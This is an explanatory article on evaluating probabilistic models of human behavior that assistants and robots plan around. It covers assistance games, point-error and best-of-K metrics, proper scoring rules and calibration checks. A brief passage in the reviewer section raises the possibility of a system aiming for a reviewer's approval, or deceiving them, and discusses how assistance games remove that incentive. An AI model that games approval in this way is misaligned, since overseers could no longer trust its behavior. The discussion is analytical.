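# How to score probabilistic models of human behavior that AI assistants plan around

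## What is a model of human behavior, and how does an assistant plan with it?

A model of human behavior, or human model, gives probabilities for what a person will do next. Robots that share a road or a workshop with people rely on such models, and so do developers who train chatbots against simulated users. In both settings, a machine chooses its actions partly by forecasting someone else's, so a bad forecast can lead to a bad action. These forecasts are hard to judge because people act differently in the same situation, and even one person's behavior may vary from day to day.

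A model of human behavior is usually defined as a function that takes the situation *s* and the person's goal *g* and gives a probability for every action *a* open to the person. Researchers write this as π_H(*a* | *s*, *g*) and call it the human's policy. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) consider goals such as the dish a cook wants to make or the folder a computer user wants to open. They add that the policy "need not be optimal in any sense". People may hesitate or take an indirect route, and the model should give those actions the probability that people will take them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the same definition but also lets the probabilities depend on earlier events.

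Knowing a person's goal is not enough to predict their action. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a driver who signals a lane change while another car is in the way. The driver may speed up and pass in front, or brake and let the other car go first. Both are sensible, but anything halfway between them is not. A forecast with two or more separate peaks in probability, such as one for each of these actions, is called multimodal.

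### The assistance game

Researchers often use the assistance game to define what a helpful machine should do with a model of a person. In this game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. Fern and colleagues studied a version called the "hidden-goal Markov decision process", and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed the two-player form. The assistant shares the person's reward but doesn't copy their desires, so a robot that watches someone look for coffee every morning should learn to fetch coffee for that person, not to want it for itself.

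In the simplest repeated form, which Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person sees the goal and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both collect the same reward. In other versions the two move at once, and then the assistant has to forecast the person's action before choosing its own. It picks the action with the highest average value:

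$$a_R^{*}=\arg\max_{a_R}\ \sum_{g} b(g)\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid s,g)\;Q(s,a_H,a_R;g)$$

Here *a_H* is the person's action and *a_R* is the assistant's. *Q* is the value of that pair of actions if the goal is *g*, counting both the immediate reward and the expected future reward. The inner sum averages this value over the person's possible actions, weighted by the probabilities the human model gives them. The outer sum averages over the goals, each weighted by *b*(*g*), the probability the assistant currently gives it.

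An assistant policy is a best response to a fixed human policy if it maximizes the expected total reward against that policy. An assistant that plans with a model of a person computes a best response to the model, which serves the person well only to the extent that the model resembles them in the ways that matter for the assistant's choice.

The assistant also uses the human model to infer the person's goal. Each time the person acts, the assistant applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's probability *b*(*g*) by π_H(*a_H* | *s*, *g*) and rescaling so that the total is 1. Goals that make the observed action likely become more probable.

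An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows both jobs. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. Fifty of each are worth 50 for any θ. If the robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely, the average θ is 0.5, and 90 of either kind are worth 45 on average, so the robot should make 50 of each. Now the person makes two paperclips. If the human model assumes that people maximize the value of their own output, θ must be at least 0.5. The average rises to 0.75, and 90 paperclips are now worth 67.5 on average, so the robot should make those. If the human model instead assumes that people choose at random, the same two paperclips carry no information about θ, and the robot should still make 50 of each.

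Exact solutions are rarely practical. Fern and colleagues proved that the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even when the environment has no randomness. The problem is hard because later rewards depend on what the assistant will have learned by then. One of their shortcuts computes *Q* as if the goal will become known right after the present step. This makes the sum easy to calculate but assigns no value to actions that only help the assistant find out what the person wants, such as asking a question. They also note that when several goals remain plausible, the shortcut often favors doing nothing, which is harmless.

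When people could respond in too many ways to list, a planner can sample possible responses from the model. Schmerling and colleagues built a simulated car that generated nearly 100,000 possible futures for the human driver every 0.3 seconds, each covering the next 1.5 seconds. The car scored its own candidate maneuvers against these futures, carried out only the first step of the best one, then planned again. Their human model takes the car's intended maneuver as an input, because a driver who sees a gap opening will behave differently from one who sees it closing.

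### Where the probabilities come from

The oldest of the common recipes is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people usually choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones, with probability falling off exponentially in the value lost:

$$\pi_H(a\mid s,g)\ \propto\ e^{\beta Q_H(s,a;g)}$$

*Q_H* is the value of the action to a person who pursues goal *g*. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that β sets how rational the person is. As β approaches zero, all actions become equally likely, and as it grows, the probability concentrates on the best ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews several justifications for the formula, including that it assumes as little as possible while fitting certain facts about observed behavior. It also points out that rival models of noisy choice are just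 as intuitive, and argues that inferring what people value will take richer accounts of their limits.

An imitation-learned model is a neural network that developers fit to records of what people did. It doesn't assume that people are rational, and it reproduces their habits, including the inefficient ones. Developers can also combine imitation with planning, using a search to look ahead for actions that serve the goal and an imitation-learned model to keep the search close to what a person would plausibly do. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried all of these as partners for training an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

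For chatbots, the human model is usually a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make one. A developer can prompt an ordinary chatbot to behave like a user, or further train a language model on real users' messages. Either way, the simulator receives a short statement of what the user wants, and the assistant does not. Both methods are in current use, and *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares a new trained simulator with prompted models as recent as GPT-5.6. The formalism is the same as before, except that an "action" is now a whole message, and the number of possible messages is enormous.

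### When the person is a reviewer

The person being modeled may also be supervising the system, and then the actions to forecast are approvals, corrections and stops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how current products arrange this supervision. OpenAI's web agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, and it requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email. The software framework LangChain lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each call that an agent makes to an outside tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says more broadly that a supervisor must be able to inspect the evidence, change a plan, pause the work, withdraw the system's access and restore a safe state. It calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if the system asks only after doing something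 irreversible.

A reviewer's response depends heavily on what the system shows them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A human model with one approval rate for everything would be badly wrong about at least one of these. A single model can also play both user and reviewer. The simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) first writes a private assessment of the assistant's latest reply, then writes the user's next message.

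A system that can predict what a reviewer will approve could aim for approval itself. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal rather than on approval, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive. The argument holds for the game as defined, but it does not guarantee that a correction will work, because the assistant still uses its human model to interpret corrections.

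Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out a small case in which a correction fails. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and the next block can go on top or at the side. For the shape the person wants, only the side is right. For the other shape, both placements are equally good. The robot's human model assumes that the person works efficiently and doesn't consider what the robot will infer. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 for the correct shape. Placing a block at the side is the most informative thing the person can do, but it raises the probability only to about 0.46. This is still below one half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. Under this human model, a robot that starts with a probability below one third for the correct shape will build the wrong one whatever the person does next. If the human model instead assumes that people choose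 their actions partly to inform the robot, the same block at the side can be enough for the robot to identify the correct shape.

### The pillar

A much smaller example is enough to compare human models by the actions they lead to. A person is walking towards a pillar and will pass either 1 m to its left (position −1), with probability 0.6, or 1 m to its right (position +1), with probability 0.4. A robot coming the other way can take the left side, take the right side, or wait. It receives a penalty of 10 for ending up in the person's way, 3 for waiting, and 0 for taking the free side. "Left" and "right" refer to the same sides of the pillar for both of them, and for simplicity, the person does not react to the robot.

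We compare four human models. The first has the correct weights, 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. The second has them swapped. The third, "certainly left", puts all its probability on the left. The fourth, "the middle", predicts only the weighted average of the two positions, which is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2.

| Human model | Robot's choice | Cost the robot expects | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
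| Correct weights | Wait | 3 | 3 |
| Swapped weights | Wait | 3 | 3 |
| Certainly left | Go right | 0 | 4 |
| The middle | Either side | 0 | 4 on the right, 6 on the left |

With the correct weights, the left side has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the right side 0.4 × 10 = 4. Waiting has a cost of 3, so the robot waits. If the model instead predicts left with certainty, the right side has a predicted cost of 0 and the robot goes right. The person is there four times in ten, so the true expected cost is 4. The model was correct that left was more likely, but because it left out the 40% chance of right, the robot chose a worse action than waiting.

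Swapping the weights does no harm here, because waiting is the best choice whenever the probability of left is between 0.3 and 0.7, and both 0.6 and 0.4 are in that range. This is luck, and it depends on the penalty for waiting. If that penalty were 5, the robot would go right under the correct model, with an expected penalty of 4, and left under the swapped model, with a true expected penalty of 6. In one of Fern and colleagues' test environments, an assistant opens doors for someone crossing a grid of rooms. The penalty for opening the wrong door is no greater than for doing nothing, so the assistant never waits.

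People do split like this around obstacles. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked participants to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 participants saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right, much like the one already there, and 41% went left. A noisily rational model predicted only 23%, because it treats each path as a separate option and so gives the right side more probability when paths are added there. The researchers' own model, which counts similar paths as partly the same option, predicted 47.5%, and with so few participants the difference from 41% was not statistically significant.

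In the pillar example, a forecast of 23% gives going left an expected cost of 2.3. Waiting has a cost of 3, so the robot sets off, even though the true expected cost of going left is 4.1. A forecast of 47.5% would have kept it waiting.

"The middle" fails differently. It predicts −0.2, which is exactly the average of where people walk, but the pillar stands at position 0, so the prediction places the person roughly inside it. A planner that takes this literally treats both sides as free, so it doesn't wait and has no reason to prefer either side. A planner that rounds the prediction to the nearer side treats left as certain and goes right without waiting.

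## Why can a model with a small average error still mislead a planner?

A robot that relies on the forecast "the middle" ends up in the person's way at least four times in ten. Yet that forecast is exactly as good as the correct one when scored by point error, a common measure of how far a single predicted position, path or action was from what the person did. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that a self-driving car uses predicted paths to rule out routes that could end in a collision, so a forecast has to include the possible paths and their probabilities.

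Two point errors dominate research on how people and cars move. Suppose a model predicts the positions ŷ₁ to ŷ_T and the person's real positions are y₁ to y_T. Then

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions along the path, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the end of the path. Statisticians often square the distance instead. When the person chooses from a short list of actions, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the person took the action to which the model assigned the highest probability.

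### One guess for two outcomes

At the pillar, the person passes at −1 with probability 0.6 and at +1 with probability 0.4. These are the long-run averages for the four human models:

| Human model | Squared error of the mean | Accuracy | Squared error averaged over the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0.96 | 60% | 1.92 |
| Swapped weights | 1.12 | 40% | 2.08 |
| Certainly left | 1.60 | 60% | 1.60 |
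| The middle | 0.96 | 60%, if rounded to the nearer side | 0.96 |

The correct model and "the middle" both have a mean of −0.2. People who go left pass 0.8 m from that point and people who go right pass 1.2 m from it, so both models have an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96. This error depends only on the forecast's mean, and no other mean would give a lower one.

This also causes problems in training. In *FlowATC*, which forecasts aircraft paths around San Francisco, Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) point out that a network trained to minimize squared error converges to the average future, even when no real maneuver matches that average. In *CoverNet*, Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019) criticized driving models that output a single path for the same reason.

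ADE and FDE use the distance without squaring it, so a different forecast scores best. Along a line, the best single prediction is then the median, which here is the left side. "Certainly left" has an average distance of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 m, against 0.96 m for "the middle". Squared error therefore favors a path through the pillar, while ADE and FDE favor false certainty about the left side, and neither forecast makes the robot wait.

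Accuracy gives a 60% forecast and a 100% forecast of the same action the same score, even though a planner may act differently on them. Accuracy is even less informative about rare actions. If users approve 97% of a coding agent's single-action requests, as Anthropic reported, a model that always predicts approval is 97% accurate but never predicts a refusal.

It may seem fairer to draw predictions at random from the whole forecast and average their errors. For squared error, the result splits into three parts:

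$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big]=(\mu_F-\mu)^2+\sigma_F^2+\sigma^2$$

*X* is a random draw from the forecast, which has mean μ_F and variance σ_F². *Y* is what the person does, with mean μ and variance σ². The forecast's variance adds to the error and nothing offsets it, so a forecast with no spread always gets the lowest score. The correct model gets 0 + 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92, twice as much as "the middle" and more than "certainly left". Plain distance has the same defect, because the average error over several positions can't be lower than the error of the best one. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate driving forecasts, writes its general error formula as this kind of average over all predicted paths, though it allows other versions.

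The effect appears in Petit and colleagues' altitude predictions on real data. A network that outputs one path had an average error of 78 m, and a single random draw from their small probabilistic model had an error of 94 m, but the closest of 20 draws was only 25 m off.

### Taking the closest of several predictions

That last figure is a best-of-K error, the field's main repair. The model offers *K* paths, and only the one closest to the truth counts:

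$$\text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\ \lVert \hat y_T^{(k)}-y_T\rVert$$

minADE does the same with the average displacement. The idea is that a model shouldn't lose points for naming a left turn and a straight path when only one of them can happen. *CAMNet* (2025), a study of vehicle prediction, calls the method standard practice and uses *K* = 6. In pedestrian research, *K* = 20 is common.

With *K* = 2 at the pillar, a model that names one path on each side always has one that is exactly right, so its error is zero whatever probabilities it gives them. Forecasts of 60% left and 99% left both get zero, although only the first makes the robot wait.

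Weights do matter if the *K* paths are random draws from the forecast, but the wrong weights then usually get the best score. Let *p* be the forecast probability of left. The error is 2 m when all *K* draws land on the wrong side and zero otherwise, so its expected value is 2 × [0.6(1 − *p*)^K + 0.4*p*^K]. The best *p* is 1 with one draw, 0.6 (the true value) with two, 0.55 with three, and 0.505 with twenty. Twenty draws is the usual setting for pedestrians, so a model gets the best score there by treating the two sides as almost equally likely.

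Thiede and Brahma (2019) worked out the case of continuous outcomes in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*. They proved that along a line, as *K* grows, the density with the lowest expected error approaches the square root of the true density, rescaled so that it totals 1. A bell curve becomes about 1.4 times too wide. Where there are already many draws, another one shortens the distance very little, but a gap in an unlikely region can lead to a large error, so it pays to move draws out there. (On a plane, the same reasoning gives the power 2/3 instead of 1/2, which is a milder distortion in the same direction.)

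They also trained a network on this error to predict highway traffic. If the network had learned the square root of the true density, squaring its output should correct it, and the best exponent over three time steps was indeed 2.00. The correction lowered the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the true position, from 5.50 to 5.12 at the last step. For pedestrians, it helped only at the first two time steps.

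### Twenty paths drawn by hand

Kothari and Alahi (2022) showed how little a model needs to know to do well on best-of-20 error. For *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, they wrote a predictor by hand that uses only a pedestrian's last velocity. It draws paths in five directions (straight ahead, and 25° and 50° to either side) at four speeds (25%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the current one). It ignores obstacles and other people. They compared it with three published networks and with their own, SGANv2, on five standard scenes of pedestrians, predicting 4.8 seconds ahead. The table gives the final error of the closest of 20 paths, in meters:

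| Scene | Hand-made | Transformer | STGAT | Social-STGCNN | SGANv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| HOTEL | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| UNIV | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ZARA1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ZARA2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the scenes, the hand-made predictor has the lowest error, at 0.58 m, compared with 0.68 m for the best network. But a planner could do little with the hand-made predictor's forecast, because it gives everyone the same fan of paths and doesn't indicate which are likely.

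Kothari and Alahi recommend using a smaller *K* and counting how often the predicted pedestrian collides with a neighbor. With *K* = 3, the hand-made predictor's average final error is 1.24 m, and three of the four networks do slightly better. The collision count is a less convincing safeguard. SGANv2 had far fewer collisions, but the hand-made predictor had fewer than Social-STGCNN in every scene and fewer than the Transformer in four of the five.

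Researchers still use best-of-20 error. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) summarizes the square-root criticism but reports a best-of-N error so readers can compare its results with those on standard datasets. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) warns that the error can fall even if the model's probabilities don't get better and it doesn't cover all the plausible futures.

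### Aircraft with two possible turns

Petit and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial clouds of 20 predicted endpoints for a plane. In one cloud, the points gather around two equally likely maneuvers, while in another they scatter over a wide area. The two clouds have similar best-of-20 errors because one of the scattered points usually lands near the plane's actual endpoint by chance. But the scattered cloud gives that endpoint a much lower density. The two-maneuver cloud has a good log score whichever route the plane takes (15.5 for one and 14.9 for the other). An air traffic control system that estimated collision risk from the scattered cloud would spread the risk over empty sky and understate it on the routes that planes fly.

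The two measures also disagreed about the team's real models, which were tested on 63,016 stretches of flight. Enlarging the network from 1.5 to 7.1 million parameters reduced the best-of-20 average error from 390.5 m to 306.1 m. But the log score about two minutes ahead worsened from 18.1 to 20.2, which means the larger network's density at the true endpoint was typically about eight times lower. The size of this gap is uncertain because the team trained each network only once and estimated the densities from 50 samples. Still, someone who chose by best-of-20 error would pick the larger network, even if they needed probabilities and so had reason to pick the smaller one.

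### Miss rate and Brier-minFDE

The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the *K* predicted endpoints falls within a set region around the true one. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) describe the two main versions in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*. The driving dataset Argoverse 2 uses a circle with a 2 m radius, and Waymo's benchmark uses a rectangle that depends on the vehicle's speed. Being closer than the limit requires doesn't improve the score, which suits a planner for which a few centimeters don't matter. But the miss rate also ignores the weights on the predictions, and with a 2 m radius in the pillar example, even a prediction of "the middle" never counts as a miss.

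Knoche and colleagues show how much these measures depend on which six paths a model reports. They trained one network to predict a full distribution, then picked six paths from the same forecasts in two ways. Picking for a small distance gave a final error of 1.03 m and a miss rate of 12.0%, while picking for wide coverage gave 1.33 m and 9.0%.

Waymo's benchmark also uses mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a model for giving high confidence to paths that end near the truth. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adopted it partly because minADE "artificially improves" as a model adds predictions, and presents it as a test of whether confidence scores are well calibrated. But the calculation uses confidence only to sort predictions, so halving every confidence leaves the result unchanged, and mAP can't show whether paths given 30% confidence occur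 30% of the time.

Brier-minFDE uses the probabilities themselves. Argoverse introduced it, according to *Foresight in Motion* (2025), and the leaderboard shown in *Argoverse 2* (2023) ranks entries by it. It adds a penalty to the final error:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE}=\text{minFDE}_K+(1-p)^2$$

*SHARP* (2026) defines *p* as the probability that the model gave to the closest path. At the pillar, the correct model has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the swapped weights, 0.80 for "certainly left" and 0.96 for "the middle". This is the first measure here that ranks the correct model above all the others.

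A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Brier-minFDE is proper when the forecast has two exactly placed paths, left and right. If the true probability of left is *q* and the forecast gives it probability *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

With three paths it fails. Suppose the person goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and stops in front of the pillar with probability 0.1. A model that names all three endpoints and gives these probabilities has an expected penalty of

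$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.3\times0.7^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.324$$

A model that instead assigns probability 2/3 to left, 1/3 to right and 0 to stopping has the lowest possible expected penalty, 0.300, even though stopping happens one time in ten.

This happens because the penalty omits the squares of the probabilities given to the paths the person did not take, which the full Brier score includes. With two paths, including them would only double the penalty, so omitting them does no harm. With more, a model can shift probability from rare paths to common ones without increasing its penalty when the common ones occur. For six paths that are nearly equally likely, the probabilities that score best on average exaggerate each path's difference from 1/6 about fivefold. The penalty also can't exceed 1, so a path that is more than a meter closer outweighs any mistake in the probabilities.

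*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists a variant that adds −log *p* instead, up to a cap. Without the cap, a model that placed every path exactly would score best by reporting the probabilities it actually estimated, however many paths there were. With the cap, lowering a probability that is small enough to reach the cap to zero adds no penalty and frees that probability for other paths, so a model can also improve its score by ruling out rare actions.

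### When point error is enough

Point errors take little computation, and a reader can judge an error in meters without any training in statistics. They also work for models that can generate paths but can't compute a path's probability density. Thiede and Brahma note that, for such models, estimating the density of a whole path is infeasible unless the path is very short.

A plain distance error can quickly expose a weak model. *Argoverse 2* reports that on the first Argoverse dataset, a baseline that used a map had a final error of 8.12 m, worse than the 7.89 m from assuming that each car would keep its current velocity. A high best-of-K error can also expose a failure, because it means that none of the predictions came close and better weights would not have helped the planner.

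When behavior has one narrow peak, a point error may be the only score a developer needs. *Measuring What Matters* describes simple errors as often sufficient on highways and in other places where road users interact little. Suppose the positions where people walk through a doorway have a standard deviation of 10 cm around its center. The best prediction is the center, and its average squared error is 0.01 m², so a much larger error means that the model is predicting the wrong place.

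A planner can't tell from the average error alone whether the distribution of people's positions has one peak. If people cross an open square in a bell curve around −0.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.98 m, then predicting −0.2 m has an average squared error of 0.96 m². The error is the same at the pillar, even though nobody walks at −0.2 m there and it is the most likely place to meet someone in the square.

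## What makes a score reward honest probabilities?

Accuracy can be a misleading way to score forecasts. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he predicted no tornado 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

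Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle each proposed a better measure. A perfect forecaster scores 1 on all three, but the measures correct for lucky guesses in different ways. Finley scored 0.216 on Gilbert's measure, 0.523 on Peirce's and 0.142 on Doolittle's.

Finley's forecasts were plain yes or no, although a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his all-clears. By the middle of the twentieth century, some forecasters were giving probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that they would study the scoring system instead of the weather and forecast something other than what they expected, which he called "playing the system". His remedy was the score that now carries his name. If the forecast gives probability *f_j* to outcome *j*, and *e_j* is 1 for the outcome that happened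 and 0 for the others, then

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_j (f_j-e_j)^2$$

The score ranges from 0 for a forecast that was certain and right to 2 for one that was certain and wrong. Brier tried it on ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on average. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42.

The log score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1951 lecture, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), he looked for a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted a connection with information theory. A few years later, John McCarthy clearly stated what such scores have in common, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

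### Proper and strictly proper

Write *S*(*p*, *q*) for the average score of a forecast *p* when the outcomes really follow the distribution *q*. The condition for a proper score is then

$$S(q,q)\le S(p,q)\qquad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

and the score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *p* = *q*. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes *q* can't expect to gain by reporting anything else. Under a strictly proper score, they expect to lose by it. (Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, count upwards, so that higher scores are better and the inequality turns round.)

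The squared error of a forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, which is why "the middle" could tie with the correct model at the pillar. The absolute difference between the probability and the outcome isn't proper, and proving this is an exercise in the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). If the person goes left with probability 0.6 and the model gives left a probability of *p*, the expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*, or 0.6 − 0.2*p*. A model that gives the true probability of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, so it scores worse than a model that is falsely certain of left, whose expected error is 0.40.

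*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) points out that propriety matters whether a person or a machine produces the probabilities. A neural network has no beliefs to misreport, but training it on an improper score still distorts its probabilities, just as training on best-of-K error spreads the predictions too widely. Training on the log score is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, and is how developers usually train language models.

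### Why the Brier and log scores are proper

Suppose that the person goes left with probability *q* and the model gives left a probability of *p*. The Brier score is 2(1 − *p*)² if the person goes left and 2*p*² if they go right. (With two outcomes, many authors drop the factor of 2.) Its expected value is

$$2q(1-p)^2+2(1-q)p^2\;=\;2q(1-q)+2(p-q)^2$$

The term 2*q*(1 − *q*) doesn't depend on the forecast *p*. The other term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

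The log score is −log *p* if the person goes left and −log(1 − *p*) if they go right. Subtracting the expected score of the true probability from that of the forecast leaves

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is never negative because −ln *x* is at least 1 − *x* for every positive *x*, with equality only at *x* = 1. Setting *x* = *p*/*q* shows that the term for left is at least *q* − *p*, and setting *x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) shows that the term for right is at least *p* − *q*. These bounds add up to zero, so no forecast beats the true probability, and only *p* = *q* matches it. The argument also works with more than two outcomes because the bounds still add up to zero.

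In both cases the expected score is the sum of an uncertainty that no forecast can remove and a penalty for departing from the truth:

$$S(p,q)=H(q)+d(p,q)$$

*H*(*q*) is the entropy, the expected score when the forecast is the true distribution, and *d*(*p*, *q*) is the divergence. For the log score, these are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from information theory, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

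At the pillar, where *q* is 0.6, the four human models have these expected scores:

| Human model | Log score (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Brier score | Divergence (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0.971 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Swapped weights | 1.088 | 0.117 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Certainly left | Infinite | Infinite | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| The middle | Infinite | Infinite | 2.00 | 1.52 |

The "middle" model assigns all its probability to the position −0.2, which counts as a third possible outcome besides the two sides. That outcome never happens, so the model always gets the worst possible Brier score.

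"Certainly left" has an infinite log score because it gives zero probability to what four in ten people do, and even one such person makes the score infinite. If the model gave left 99% instead, its expected log score would be 2.67 bits, while its Brier score would only fall from 0.80 to 0.78.

These are long-run averages, and a worse model can easily score better on a single case. If the next person goes right, the swapped weights get a Brier score of 0.32 and the correct weights get 0.72. If people choose independently, the expected gap between these two models' average log scores reaches twice its standard error after about 100 people. A model that gives each side 50% has an expected log score of 1.000 bits, only 0.029 more than the correct model. Telling those two apart by the same standard takes nearly 400 people.

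The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of strictly proper scores. McCarthy found a general way to construct them, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to any kind of outcome. For two outcomes, the construction starts with any curve *H*(*q*) between *q* = 0 and *q* = 1 that bends downwards everywhere, like an arch. The tangent to the curve at the forecast *p* gives the scores. Its height at *q* = 1 is the score if the person goes left, and its height at *q* = 0 is the score if they go right. Its height at the true probability is the expected score. The tangent touches the arch only at *p* and lies above it everywhere else, so the expected score is lowest when *p* is the true probability, which makes the score strictly proper. For the Brier score, the arch is 2*q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.6, the tangent drawn at 0.4 has a height of 0.56 and the arch has a height of 0.48, which are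 the expected scores of the swapped and the correct weights.

### Checking calibration

A developer who sees a poor score still has to find out what is wrong with the model. One common fault is that its probabilities don't match how often people take each action. A human model is calibrated if, for every *p*, people go left in a fraction *p* of the cases where the model gives a probability *p* of going left. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, describe a calibrated forecast as one where nobody could tell the real outcome from a random draw from the forecast.

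A reliability diagram checks calibration for yes-or-no events. The developer sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Brier printed an early version as a table of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster gave rain less than a 20% chance, which is close enough, but only 50% of the time when the forecaster gave it 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but was far too confident when predicting rain.

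Machine learning researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). If bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *n* forecasts, with an average forecast of *p̄_b* and an observed frequency of *o_b*, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b-\bar p_b\rvert$$

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 60% for half of the people and 80% for the other half, but the true frequencies are the other way round. If one bin covers everything from 50% to 100%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.2. Narrow bins can make the ECE too high, because each bin holds fewer people and chance alone produces gaps between forecasts and frequencies. With ten people per bin and a true probability of 0.6, a perfectly calibrated model has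 an average ECE of 0.12. With a thousand per bin, it is about 0.012. Two ECEs are therefore hard to compare unless the bins and the amount of data are the same. Developers also often compute the ECE only for the action the model rates most likely, which leaves the probabilities of all the other actions unchecked.

Developers can check the calibration of forecasts for a quantity, such as a position, without choosing an event. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the share of the forecast's probability that lies at or below the real outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes fall in each successive tenth of the forecast's probability, so a histogram of PIT values is flat. When a model only produces samples, a rank histogram provides the same check. The developer draws, say, nine positions from the model and notes where the real one ranks among them. Each of the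 ten possible ranks should come up equally often.

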